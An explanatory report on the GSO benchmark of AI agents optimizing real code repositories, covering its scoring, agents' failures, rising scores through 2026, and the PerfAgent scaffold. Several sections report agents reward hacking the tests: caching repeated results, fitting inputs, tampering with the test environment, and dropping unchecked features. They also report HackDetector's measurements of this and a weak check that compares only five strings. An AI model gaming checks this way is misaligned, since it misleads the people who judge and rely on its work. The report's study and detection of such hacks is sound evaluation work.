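# AI agents' success at matching expert code optimization: the GSO benchmark, 2025–2026

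## What GSO asks of an agent and how it scores the answer

GSO (Global Software Optimization) is a benchmark that tests how well AI agents can make existing software run faster. An agent here is a language model together with a scaffold, the software through which the model reads files, edits code and runs commands. In each of the 102 tasks, the agent receives a real code repository (a software project's files and their history) and must write a patch, a set of edits to the code, that speeds up a given operation. The target is the speed that an expert developer reached on the same code. A group at UC Berkeley released the benchmark in May 2025. Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) reported in *GSO* that the best agent at the time solved fewer than 5% of the tasks.

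### Performance optimization

Optimizing a program's performance means changing it to do the same work with fewer resources, usually time but sometimes memory or power. Using less of one resource often means using more of another. For example, a program that stores earlier results can answer repeated requests sooner, but it needs more memory. GSO measures only time, and Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out memory use and how easy the new code is to maintain.

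To optimize a program, a developer repeatedly times it, looks for the bottleneck (the part that slows it down most) and changes that part. The change may be a better algorithm, a loop moved from Python into a faster compiled language such as C, or the use of SIMD instructions, which let a processor apply one operation to several numbers at once.

One GSO task is to speed up how Pillow, a Python imaging library, counts the frames in a TIFF file, which can hold several images. The old code loaded the frames one after another, and the work grew with the square of the number of frames. An agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini model wrote a patch that reads a few bytes per frame to find the position of the next one, then jumps to it. The patch produces the same count, and Shetty and colleagues report a speedup of about 4.2 times on the project's website.

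In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the opening lecture of an MIT course on performance engineering, Leiserson (2018) lists a dozen properties that usually matter more to programmers than speed, including correctness and reliability. Speed still matters because it is "the currency of computing", meaning that programmers can give up some of it to get those other properties.

### What one task contains

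The agent starts with the repository as it was before the expert's change. It also gets a build script and one performance test, a short program that times a realistic use of the repository. It does not see the expert's change, called the reference patch, or the hidden tests, which run the same part of the code on other workloads.

In the prompt, Shetty and colleagues tell the agent to cut the runtime of the visible test. The agent may edit only non-test files, must keep the repository functionally equivalent to the original, and must look for general improvements rather than tune the code to the test's particular inputs. They suggest that it explore the repository, write a script that times the example, edit the source, rebuild, and time the example again. The agent then submits a patch, which succeeds if it applies cleanly, passes every correctness check, and runs about as fast as the reference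 patch across all of the task's tests. The hidden tests help enforce the requirement for general improvements, since a shortcut that works only for the visible inputs doesn't speed up the others.

Shetty and colleagues print one test in full, for a text-replacement function in numpy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays. An untimed setup step downloads a novel from Project Gutenberg, splits it into lines, adds 1,000 random strings and shuffles the collection. The timed part makes three replacements throughout the collection, such as "the" to "THE". The test then compares the output with a stored reference result.

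That comparison checks only the output's shape and the first five of its several thousand strings, so a patch that garbled the rest would pass this test. Other tests in the benchmark compare whole arrays element by element, so the strictness of the correctness check varies from task to task.

### How the tasks came about

Writing these tasks by hand would be slow, so Shetty and colleagues took them from the commit histories of public projects. A commit is a change that a developer saves to a repository. If a test runs much faster on the code after a commit than before it, and gives the same output, the commit was an optimization and serves as the expert solution.

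The project's code repository, GSO (2025), describes the pipeline in four steps. First, a language model, helped by simple rules about code changes, searches popular open-source projects for commits that look like performance work. The pipeline then identifies which user-facing functions each commit affects, and collects the commit message, the relevant files and any linked discussion. A language model uses this material to write performance tests. One of them, for the llama-cpp repository, has a 7-billion-parameter language model generate replies to prompts from a dataset of chat conversations. Finally, the pipeline runs the tests on the code before and after the commit, and keeps the commit only if several tests show a substantial speed-up with unchanged output.

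The background material made a real difference to the yield. With it, 43.3% of commits survived the last step, against 32.5% without it.

Shetty and colleagues then reviewed the remaining tasks by hand. They removed those with weak tests or results they could not reproduce, and chose the rest for variety in size, language and technique. They also tried early candidates on a few models to see how a model might cheat. Some expert commits were too easy to match because storing a function's past outputs gave the same speed. In another case, the test called a function repeatedly with the same arguments to get a steady measurement, and models saved the first answer and returned it on every later call. The team moved the repetition outside the test script so that the script would not encourage this. Where tests covered too narrow a range of inputs, the team added more varied ones or dropped the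 task.

The result leans heavily on two projects:

| Repository | Tasks | Languages | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| numpy | 36 | Python, C, C++ | scientific computing |
| pandas | 34 | Python, Cython | data analysis |
| pillow-simd | 7 | Python, C | image processing |
| pillow | 4 | Python, C | image processing |
| pydantic | 4 | Python | data validation |
| tornado | 4 | Python | web and networking |
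| tokenizers | 4 | Python, Rust | text preparation for language models |
| transformers | 4 | Python | running machine learning models |
| datasets | 3 | Python | machine learning data |
| llama-cpp | 2 | Python, C, C++ | running language models |

Numpy and pandas supply 70 of the 102 tasks, so a GSO score largely measures how well an agent optimizes the internals of Python's two main data libraries. The four machine learning repositories at the bottom of the table supply 13. In 60 of the 102 tasks, the expert edited code in a language other than Python, such as C, C++, Rust or Cython (a dialect of Python that compiles to C). Many of the slow spots in pandas, for example, are in its compiled code.

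### How the score works

Scoring starts from runtimes. Write $T(C,i)$ for the time that test $i$ takes on code version $C$, with $C_h$ for the code with the human reference patch and $C_a$ for the code with the agent's patch. The agent's speed-up on test $i$, relative to the expert, is

$$s_i = \frac{T(C_h,i)}{T(C_a,i)}$$

A value above 1 means that the agent's version is faster. A task has several tests, and GSO combines their $n$ ratios with the harmonic mean:

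$$S(C_h,C_a) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{T(C_a,i)}{T(C_h,i)}\right)^{-1}$$

To compute $S(C_h,C_a)$, the agent's time on each test is divided by the expert's time, and the score is the reciprocal of the average of these ratios. The patch succeeds at threshold $p$ if it is correct and $S(C_h,C_a) \geq p$. The standard threshold is 0.95, so the agent's version can take about 5% longer than the expert's on average.

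The formula does not include the original code's running time, and there is no partial credit. Suppose a task has a single test, which takes 40 seconds with the original code and 10 seconds with the reference patch. The agent has to get it down to about 10.5 seconds. A patch that reaches 20 seconds doubles the program's speed but scores the same as a patch that does nothing.

The choice of mean can decide whether a patch passes. Take a task with three tests:

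| Test | Reference patch | Agent's patch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 8 s | 1.25 |
| 2 | 10 s | 10 s | 1.00 |
| 3 | 10 s | 14 s | 0.71 |

The geometric mean, which earlier work on code speed commonly used, multiplies the ratios and takes the cube root:

$$(1.25 \times 1.00 \times 0.714)^{1/3} \approx 0.96$$

That would be a pass. The harmonic mean gives

$$\frac{3}{0.8 + 1.0 + 1.4} = \frac{3}{3.2} \approx 0.94$$

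and the patch fails. Under the geometric mean, doubling the speed on one test exactly makes up for halving it on another. Under the harmonic mean it does not, because halving the speed adds a full unit to the sum in the denominator while doubling it takes away only half a unit.

Shetty and colleagues wanted this asymmetry because agents had exploited scoring without it. In their example, a patch with ratios of 0.1 and 1,000 on two tests makes one workload ten times slower but still has a geometric mean of 10. Its harmonic mean is about 0.2. They also considered and rejected a geometric mean with a penalty subtracted for uneven results, because it would penalize a patch for doing unusually well on one test. Under the harmonic mean, a patch can still offset a slow result on one test with a fast result on another, to a limited extent. With three tests, a patch that makes the first almost instantaneous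 and matches the expert on the second can take 2.15 times as long as the expert on the third and still pass.

The headline number is then a simple share. For $N$ tasks and $K$ attempts at each,

$$\mathrm{Opt}_p@K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{at least one of the } K \text{ attempts at task } j \text{ succeeds at threshold } p\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Opt@K without a subscript means $p = 0.95$. Opt@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt, and with 102 tasks each one is worth about one percentage point. Opt@10 is more generous than it may sound, since one good patch among ten is enough and the agent does not have to know which one it is. Lowering $p$ makes the test easier, until at $p = 0$ a patch only has to be correct.

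Some patches pass every test by gaming the tests rather than by properly optimizing the code, as Shetty and Jain (2025) documented. The GSO leaderboard now lists a hack-adjusted score beside the unadjusted one.

### The standard run, and who runs it

In the original experiments, Shetty and colleagues ran every model in the same scaffold, OpenHands, an open-source platform that gives the model a file editor and a command line. The agent had three hours per task and 20 minutes per step, long enough to recompile a large C project more than once. Each task ran in its own container on one type of Google Cloud machine, with 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory. The expert's and the agent's versions run on the same hardware, which is meant to keep the score from depending on the machine. The team sampled three attempts per task to estimate Opt@1. In February 2026 the project released integrations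 with other scaffolds, so newer scores may not come from OpenHands.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also publishes GSO scores on its benchmarking hub. Its *GSO* page takes the scores from the GSO leaderboard, and Epoch AI does not run the tests itself. Its *Included benchmarks* page lists GSO among the external leaderboards. For these, Epoch AI relies on each benchmark's creators to verify the results, and it says it has less insight into them than into its own results. A score on the hub therefore doesn't independently confirm the same score on the GSO leaderboard.

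Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark that Shetty and colleagues contrast with GSO. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python repositories. Each problem is a real issue report that three software experts reviewed for fairness. The agent gets the report's text and the code from before the fix, and it solves the problem if its patch passes the repository's tests, which the agent does not see.

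OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Every frontier model it tested could also reproduce some of the reference fixes or problem texts from memory. Epoch AI's page for its *SWE-bench Verified* runs now carries the label "Flawed".

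GSO solutions also require more code than those in SWE-bench Verified. Shetty and colleagues found that the median reference solution changes 108 lines in GSO and 6 in SWE-bench Verified. Some GSO commits include cleanup and documentation that didn't improve speed, which inflates the GSO figure somewhat, but hardly enough to explain an eighteenfold difference.

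## 2025: under 5 percent at launch, and why agents failed

In May 2025, Shetty and colleagues tested six models on GSO: GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4.0 from Anthropic. Claude 4.0 did best, but its Opt@1 was under 5%, meaning it solved at most five of the 102 tasks. GPT-4o solved none.

Claude 4.0 failed more tasks because its patches did not speed up the code enough than because they were incorrect. Shetty and colleagues also scored the patches with the speed threshold at zero, so that a patch only had to be correct. Claude 4.0 then passed 70% of tasks and o4-mini passed 45%, though a patch that changes nothing would also pass. Claude 4.0 therefore failed about 30% of tasks because of incorrect patches and more than 65% because of insufficient speed.

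*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran the published patches from Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model from July 2025, and found that 64.7% were correct. Only 23.5% of all the patches made the program at least 1.2 times as fast as the original, and 9.8% came within the required 5% of the expert. So nearly two thirds of the correct patches made little or no difference to speed.

### More steps, more attempts and a plan

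Shetty and colleagues then gave the agents more to work with. They first varied the number of attempts and the number of steps in each, where a step is one action such as editing a file or running a command. Because of cost and usage limits, they did this only for o4-mini and Claude 3.5:

| Model | Eight attempts of 50 steps | One attempt of 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 5.0% |

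Both columns allow 400 steps in total, and eight short attempts did far better than one long one. The comparison is a little unfair to the long attempt, since an agent with eight attempts doesn't have to identify which of its patches is good. Also, even with 200 or more steps available, 75% of runs ended before step 100. Because the agents of early 2025 mostly left the extra steps unused, the experiment is weak evidence of what a longer effort could have achieved.

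More attempts helped, but the gains tailed off after about eight. On the project's website, Shetty and colleagues put the success rate at about 15%, even with ten tries and a perfect judge to pick the best one. Bad luck on a single attempt therefore can't explain much of the failure rate.

The remaining experiment tested whether the agents mainly lacked the right idea. A language model turned each expert commit into a plan of up to ten points, which named the bottleneck, the files to edit and the change to make in each. For example, the plan for a numpy function that computes products of vectors is to replace the Python version with compiled C code, and it lists eight files by path. With these plans, o4-mini's Opt@1 reached only 5.7%. Even when told what was slow and how to fix it, o4-mini usually failed to write code that matched the expert's speed. Shetty and colleagues tried this only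 with o4-mini, a small model, and a stronger one might have used the plans better.

### How the agents failed

To see what went wrong, Shetty and colleagues read some of the runs, listed the types of failure, and had o4-mini compare every run with the expert's patch and assign it a type. The resulting percentages are rough, and weaker evidence than the individual patches, because a model classified the runs and some of them were its own.

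Agents did much better on tasks in which the expert edited only Python. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini solved 21.4% of these tasks and 4.0% of the others. A gap remained after the launch models. Deng and colleagues found that an agent built on GPT-5.1, from November 2025, solved 31.0% of the Python-only tasks and 11.7% of the rest in a single attempt. In *FormulaCode* (2026), another benchmark of code optimization, agents also struggled where the expert had moved work into lower-level code. They did better than the experts where the expert had run operations in parallel or in batches.

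Libraries such as numpy do their heavy computation in compiled code that users call through Python. An agent that edits only the Python often can't change the code that takes the most time. One task was to speed up `ufunc.at`, which changes the values at chosen positions in an array. The test makes 500,000 such updates to an array of a million numbers, and numpy carries them out in C. The agent, running on o4-mini, scrolled through the C files, decided not to edit them, and wrote a Python function that intercepts the call and handles a few simple cases differently. This patch failed. Shetty and colleagues report that o4-mini avoided C and C++ files 40% of the time when the expert had needed to change them.

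Claude 3.5 edited C more readily, sometimes where the expert had needed only Python, but it made basic errors in the C code. For a task on shrinking images in Pillow, it wrote SIMD code that processed eight pixels at once. The code accessed memory unsafely at the edges of the image, and the program crashed.

Many other patches were too small. In over 60% of the failed runs, the agent edited at most 15% as many lines as the expert. One agent, asked to speed up how Pillow blends semi-transparent images, added two compiler flags to the build file. The flags didn't make the code faster because the project already builds with optimization turned on. The expert had written SIMD instructions by hand, with one version for eight pixels at a time, another for four, and a fallback for the remainder.

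Some agents wrote shortcuts that covered only a narrow case. In pandas, o4-mini added a faster way to format dates, but only for monthly periods in the default format. The tests covered many other cases and showed no measurable speed-up. For numpy's text replacement, o4-mini joined all the strings into one, made the replacement once and split the result again. Numpy stores an array's strings at a fixed width, so it truncated any string that grew beyond that width, and the patch failed the correctness check.

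Agents also misjudged what was slow. One tried to speed up numpy's substring counting by splitting the work across threads and processes. Python normally lets only one thread run Python code at a time, and starting a process takes time, so the program got slower. After several failures, the agent concluded that numpy's string operations were "already highly optimized". The expert had sped them up by replacing slow Python-based methods with C++ code.

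Deng and colleagues saw the same mistake in later agents and offered an explanation. A developer normally finds a bottleneck with a profiler, a tool that measures how long each part of a program takes. Agents often skipped this step or used Python's built-in profiler, which measures only the Python layer. In numpy's text replacement, 80% of the running time goes to C code that creates an object for each string, and that profiler can't show it. Agents also had trouble finding what to optimize in *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark of 498 similar tasks on which they averaged less than 0.23 times the expert's speed-up.

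In the experiment with plans, o4-mini was given the bottleneck and still failed about 94% of the time. This suggests that better profiling would not have been enough, at least for o4-mini. Agents probably had trouble both finding bottlenecks and fixing them, and solving either problem alone would have left most of the tasks unsolved.

Stopping early also contributed to agents' failures. According to Deng and colleagues, an agent typically finishes once its patch passes the tests and shows a noticeable speed-up, even if much more is possible. The GSO team later reported similar behavior, saying that earlier models often "patched symptoms" or committed too soon to one approach and got stuck.

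### Where the agents succeeded

A few patches were better than the expert's. Shetty and colleagues note that in the Pillow task on counting a TIFF file's frames, the expert only added a simple check, while o4-mini replaced the whole counting method. Claude 3.5 also did better than the expert on a pandas function that looks up the positions of values in an index. The expert's version still enlarged the results array as it filled up, though in better-chosen steps, while Claude 3.5 counted the matches first and created an array of exactly the right size.

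The TIFF patch is short and entirely in Python. It needed a good idea about the file format but little of the careful work in compiled code where other attempts failed.

Other successful patches were more modest than the expert's. In the web framework Tornado, the expert redesigned how the program queues outgoing data. The agent added a shortcut for when the queue is empty, which was enough for the tests but doesn't speed up several writes in quick succession. In another pandas task, Claude 3.5 sped up a lookup partly by storing earlier results, which helps in the test because it repeats its lookups ten times. The patch counted as a success in May 2025, but storing results this way is close to what the team later called reward hacking.

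### Why optimization was harder than fixing bugs

The same models did much better on SWE-bench Verified. GSO's expert patches are far longer, and most include non-Python code, but neither difference alone explains the gap, because a short Python patch can sometimes outperform the expert's.

The expert target probably matters more. An agent that has reproduced a bug can usually check whether its fix worked. In optimization, it can measure its own speedup but not the expert's. A patch that doubles the program's speed may be close to the limit, or the expert may have made the program ten times faster. An experienced developer has some sense of how much faster the program could get. An agent that stops at the first clear improvement fails on GSO, even though stopping there would be sensible by the standards of bug fixing.

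GSO gives no partial credit, so near misses count as failures. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pooled the results of ten public submissions, including some from much stronger 2026 models, on the 39 GSO tasks whose reference patches still met the benchmark's own standard on four types of machine. No submission matched the expert on nine of these tasks. All nine had at least one correct patch, though, and the best patch for each task reached a median of 85.3% of the expert's speed-up.

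Near misses probably explain less of the low scores in 2025, because if they had been common, more of Kimi K2's patches would have made the program at least 1.2 times as fast.

### Summer 2025

New models brought small gains over the summer. In an update after GPT-5 came out in August, the GSO team had OpenAI's o3 in first place, with GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 close behind. Two open-weight Chinese models, Qwen and Kimi, were not far off. The per-task results that Shetty and colleagues later released give these success rates:

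| Model | Share of recorded tasks solved |
|---|---|
| o3 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.1% |
| GPT-5 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 5.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.0% |

The shares leave out tasks without a recorded result, so they can differ from the leaderboard's scores, which are out of all 102 tasks. The difference is tiny for GPT-5, whose official score Chen and colleagues give as 6.86%, or seven tasks.

The ranking of models below o3 means little. For a score of 7% on 102 tasks, the standard error from chance alone is about 2.5 percentage points, which is more than the gap between Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2. Kimi K2 scored 5.0%, but Deng and colleagues measured 9.8% when they ran its patches on a different type of machine. When a model solves so few tasks, a handful of borderline results can double its score.

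### HackDetector

In the launch paper, Shetty and colleagues wrote that models were already trying to overfit the tests, but that the test suite caught these attempts for the time being. By November, Shetty and Jain had seen a growing number of patches that passed the tests by gaming them, and they released HackDetector, an automated system for finding such patches.

For each patch, HackDetector compiles a file with the relevant tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a short set of criteria for telling a real improvement from a hack. GPT-5 reads the file several times independently, giving a verdict and its reasons each time. HackDetector adopts the majority verdict and uses its share of the votes as a measure of confidence, so four "hack" verdicts out of five give 80% confidence that the patch is a hack.

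Voting reduces random errors by the judge, GPT-5, but can't correct a mistake it makes every time. Shetty and Jain tuned the system by checking hundreds of the detected hacks by hand, which works well for finding false alarms but poorly for finding hacks the system missed. GPT-5 was also on the leaderboard, so it judged its own patches as well as those of other models.

Shetty and Jain ran HackDetector on all attempts by recent frontier models, including those that had failed the correctness tests. On average, it classified 30% of a model's attempts as reward hacks. Hacks that passed the tests made up 18% of all attempts, and for o3 the figure was as high as 30%. The hacks stored the results of earlier calls, tuned the code to the tests' inputs, interfered with the test environment, or removed features that the tests didn't check.

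Most of these hacks didn't raise the score, because a patch also has to reach 95% of the expert's speed. Shetty and Jain found that the share of hacks fell as they raised the speed threshold, which they take as a sign that most of the tricks were crude. The hidden tests and the harmonic mean also help keep hacks from raising the score.

The filter was far from complete. Hacks still made up 1% to 5% of attempts at the 95% threshold, a large share given that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time, scored only 14.7% according to Chen and colleagues. When the leaderboard began counting detected hacks as failures, o3 dropped from second place to sixth. Deng and colleagues combined GSO's judge with a second detection method and found that Kimi K2's score fell from 9.8% to 3.9%, with only four of the ten tasks on which it had matched the expert still counting.

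## Late 2025 to 2026: scores pass 40 percent

Scores rose quickly from November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to solve more than a quarter of GSO's tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 44.1% in April 2026. The table compares Opt@1 with SWE-bench Verified scores for the leading models of those months and two earlier models. The last column covers only the 42 bugs in SWE-bench Verified rated as taking one to four hours to fix.

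| Model | Released | GSO | SWE-bench Verified | Longer bugs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 6.9% | 69.0% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 14.7% | 70.0% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 18.6% | 76.4% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 26.5% | 76.4% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 27.5% | 75.8% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 41.2% | 78.2% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | 44.1% | 82.0% | 64% |
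| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 40.2% | 82.6% | 50% |

The release dates come from Epoch AI. Chen and colleagues collected most of the GSO scores from the public leaderboard. The two April scores come from per-task results released by Shetty and colleagues and now stored in a Stanford database. The database lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 42.4%, or 42 of 99 recorded tasks, but the table divides by all 102 tasks. The bug-fixing scores come from *SWE-bench Verified* by Vals AI (2026), a company that tests language models. Vals AI ran every model in the same minimal scaffold, with a command line as the only tool.

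GPT-5 scored 62 points lower on GSO than on SWE-bench Verified, but the gap narrowed to 50 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 37 for Claude Opus 4.6. It then stopped narrowing because bug-fixing scores rose as well. Anthropic's own SWE-bench Verified scores, as listed by There's An AI For That, are higher than those used here, at 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. With Anthropic's scores, the gap is still about 11 points smaller for Opus 4.7 than for Opus 4.5.

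Easy bugs account for much of the remaining gap, since 455 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are rated as taking under an hour to fix. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same on the longer bugs as on GSO, but Claude Opus 4.7 again scored much higher on the bugs than on GSO. This comparison is rough because it uses only 42 bugs, so each one is worth more than two percentage points.

SWE-bench Verified is no longer useful for measuring whether the gap is closing. Vals AI stopped running it on new models after Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0%. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems contain errors, so a score that high may partly reflect fixes memorized in training. GSO's reference patches are also public, so memorization could explain some of the gains on GSO too.

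Small differences between the 2026 models' scores mean little. A score of 44% on 102 tasks has a standard error of about five points from chance alone, which is more than the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Scores also depend on the amount of reasoning. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, solved about 31% of the tasks at its highest reasoning setting and about 25% one setting lower.

All of these scores are unadjusted. The GSO leaderboard has hack-adjusted scores, which are lower, but neither Chen and colleagues nor the Stanford database reproduces them.

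The per-task record ends with the two April models, but stronger ones have since appeared. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Claude Fable 5 in June, and OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5 solved 93% of the longer bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.7. The best agents of late 2026 would therefore probably score well above 44% on GSO.

### What changed in the models

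After Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro came out, the GSO team reported that these models explored more, started making changes earlier in a run, and revised in shorter cycles. They also considered alternative approaches and how an algorithm scales with the size of its input, and they planned more explicitly before editing.

The team concluded that extra time helps only if the agent uses it well, which for optimization seems to mean informed trial and error. An agent can waste a run by reading code or testing too much. This fits the 2025 experiments, in which agents left most of their steps unused and a higher step limit helped little.

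The team briefly describes how the models behaved, but reports no experiment to separate the causes and doesn't explain what in training produced the change. The description also predates Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 14 more tasks than GPT-5.2, the largest single increase in the series.

### PerfAgent: the same model in a better scaffold

In July 2026, Deng and colleagues showed that a better scaffold could also produce a large gain. Their new scaffold, PerfAgent, raised GPT-5.1's hack-adjusted score from 19.6% to 39.2%.

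Before the agent starts, PerfAgent runs the visible test repeatedly for ten seconds under py-spy, a profiler that interrupts the program 100 times a second and records which functions are running. Unlike Python's built-in profiler, py-spy also covers compiled code. PerfAgent discards the samples from the test's setup and groups the rest by function. A language model then writes a short summary of where the program spends its time, which the agent receives with its instructions.

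When the agent submits a patch, PerfAgent rebuilds the project and runs the existing tests that the change affects, which on GSO means 66% to 99% fewer tests than the full suite. If the build or a test fails, the agent gets the error output. Otherwise it gets the measured speed-up, a new profile and a request to keep optimizing. This repeats until the agent has made five submissions or reached a limit of $5 or 200 steps. PerfAgent then keeps the fastest correct patch.

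On the task about numpy's text replacement, GPT-5.1 first wrote a shortcut in C that made the test 1.4 times as fast as the original. Adding a Python shortcut raised this to 2.4 times. The new profile showed that creating an object for each string still took a lot of time, which neither shortcut could remove. GPT-5.1 then wrote a dedicated C function for the whole replacement, which made the test 5.6 times as fast as the original. The next profile showed a repeated calculation of string lengths, and removing it raised the figure to 5.9 times. The fifth version was slightly slower, so PerfAgent returned the fourth. In the ordinary OpenHands scaffold, the agent had stopped at its first shortcut.

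Deng and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately, all with GPT-5.1:

| Scaffold | Correct patches | Opt@1 | Hack-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 88.2% | 20.6% | 19.6% |
| Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold | 89.2% | 18.6% | 17.7% |
| Loop with timings only | 91.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% |
| Loop with timings and tests | 96.1% | 24.5% | 20.6% |
| Loop with timings and profiles | 95.1% | 36.3% | 34.4% |
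| PerfAgent (all of these) | 96.1% | 44.1% | 39.2% |

Half of the gain came from refusing the first patch and reporting its speed. This supports the view that agents had been stopping too early. Adding tests without profiles removed almost all of that gain. The patches were correct more often, but fewer gave a substantial speed-up, perhaps because the agent made safer changes after seeing tests fail. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

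The agent's score depended on the form of the profiling information. When Deng and colleagues gave the agent only instructions for using the profiler, it scored 16.7%, no better than OpenHands. With PerfAgent, GPT-5.1 edited compiled-language code on 48% of tasks, up from 31%. Its success rate on tasks where the expert had changed non-Python code rose from 11.7% to 31.7%.

Extra computation doesn't explain the result. Deng and colleagues ran OpenHands five times per task and picked the best patch using the hidden tests, which no real agent could use. This method scored 26.5% at an average cost of $11.01 per task, compared with $2.88 for PerfAgent.

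On the same machine, PerfAgent solved 27 tasks that OpenHands failed and failed 7 that OpenHands solved. Comparing PerfAgent with the leaderboard is less safe because Deng and colleagues used a different type of machine. The OpenHands patches that scored 20.6% on their machine had solved only 14 tasks, or 13.7%, in the GSO team's records. PerfAgent's unadjusted 44.1% equals Claude Opus 4.7's leaderboard score, which would make the scaffold worth about five months of model progress if the two scores were comparable.

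The scaffold also needs a capable model. With Kimi K2, PerfAgent raised the hack-adjusted score only from 3.9% to 5.9%, a difference of two tasks. Deng and colleagues found that open-weight models had trouble finding the relevant parts of a profile and implementing the optimizations it suggested. In other kinds of coding, a scaffold can help weaker models more. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports results on a benchmark of longer software engineering tasks. Switching from a plain command-line scaffold to Codex raised GPT-5.4 from 50.5% to 54.7% and the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano from 37.4% to 52.1%.

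The newest model that Deng and colleagues tested is from November 2025, so it is unclear how much PerfAgent would add to a 2026 model. Later models may already do some of what PerfAgent forces an agent to do, so I expect the gains from PerfAgent and from newer models to overlap.

Asking an agent to keep improving a measured time also encourages cheating. Hack adjustment removed five of PerfAgent's successes on GSO, but only one of OpenHands's. The problem was worse on 100 tasks from SWE-fficiency, a similar benchmark, where an early version of the loop reported timings from repeated runs. Eighteen of the agent's successful patches there were hacks, most of which stored a result and reused it. When Deng and colleagues timed only the first run, the number of hacks fell to three.

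### Does the score depend on the machine?

To make the score hold across machines, Shetty and colleagues time the expert's and the agent's versions on the same hardware. This cancels differences in overall speed, but an optimization can still help more on one processor than on another. In one pillow-simd task, the OpenHands patch used SIMD instructions, while PerfAgent's patch spread the work across processor cores. The number of cores and the SIMD instructions available can affect which patch comes closer to the expert's performance.

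Chen and colleagues tested the expert's side of the ratio in July 2026 by running every reference patch three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, including the type that GSO normally uses. The machines had Intel and AMD processors that Google introduced between 2019 and 2025. All four types had the same number of virtual processors and the same amount of memory.

| Condition | Tasks that met it |
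|---|---|
| Every run completed with a usable result | 98 of 102 |
| The reference patch was faster than the original code in every run | 91 of 102 |
| The reference patch met GSO's own validity rule in every run | 39 of 102 |

The four tasks that did not complete had technical problems, such as a missing external file and an instruction that one of the processors didn't support. To enter the benchmark, a task had to meet the validity rule, which requires the reference patch to make each selected test run at least 1.2 times as fast as it did with the original code, or 1.1 times for some tasks with few tests.

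The figure of 39 understates the benchmark's stability. A task fails if a single test falls just below the limit in one of twelve runs, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may exclude usable tasks. Across the tasks that ran, the median reference patch cut running time by 54%, and that reduction typically varied by only about four percentage points between runs. For most tasks, the expert's improvement is much larger than the variation between runs.

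The seven tasks that completed, but in which the reference patch was not always faster than the original code, are more worrying. Whenever the reference patch is slower, a patch that changes nothing could count as matching the expert.

Chen and colleagues did not measure how much each agent's score varies between machines. The best available evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, whose rescoring raised Kimi K2's count of solved tasks from 5 to 10 and GPT-5.1's from 14 to 21. Nine of GPT-5.1's tasks had no recorded result in the original data, so the change of machine may not explain its whole increase. Even so, a change of hardware could plausibly move a score by several points, which is enough to reorder the top three models but far too little to explain the rise from 7 solved tasks to 45.

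On 30 of the 39 stable tasks, at least one of the ten public submissions matched the expert. This measure is optimistic because it takes the best of the ten on each task. Chen and colleagues examined the other nine tasks, where the best patches mostly came close, along with 57 similar cases from SWE-fficiency. In 32 of these 66 cases, the best patch used the same broad kind of optimization as the expert's. Agents had often found a suitable approach but had not taken it far enough.

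### Comparison with SWE-fficiency

GSO and SWE-fficiency rank models differently. Chen and colleagues compared eight submissions that appear on both leaderboards and found that 9 of the 28 pairs were in opposite order. GPT-5 was seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

Part of the disagreement comes from how SWE-fficiency combines its tasks. For each task $i$, it divides the agent's speed-up by the expert's to get a ratio $r_i$. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratios over all $N$ tasks, with a minimum of 0.001 for each:

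$$\mathrm{Score} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} 1/\max(r_i,\,0.001)}$$

A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum, and a task at the minimum adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and scored the minimum on one would therefore score $498/1{,}497$, or about 0.33. In each of the eight submissions, the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the total weight. GSO avoids this by weighting every task equally, though it gives no credit for near misses.

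This scoring rule also makes SWE-fficiency's averages misleadingly low. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest official score of the eight, 0.225, but on the median task its speed-up was 0.986 times the expert's.

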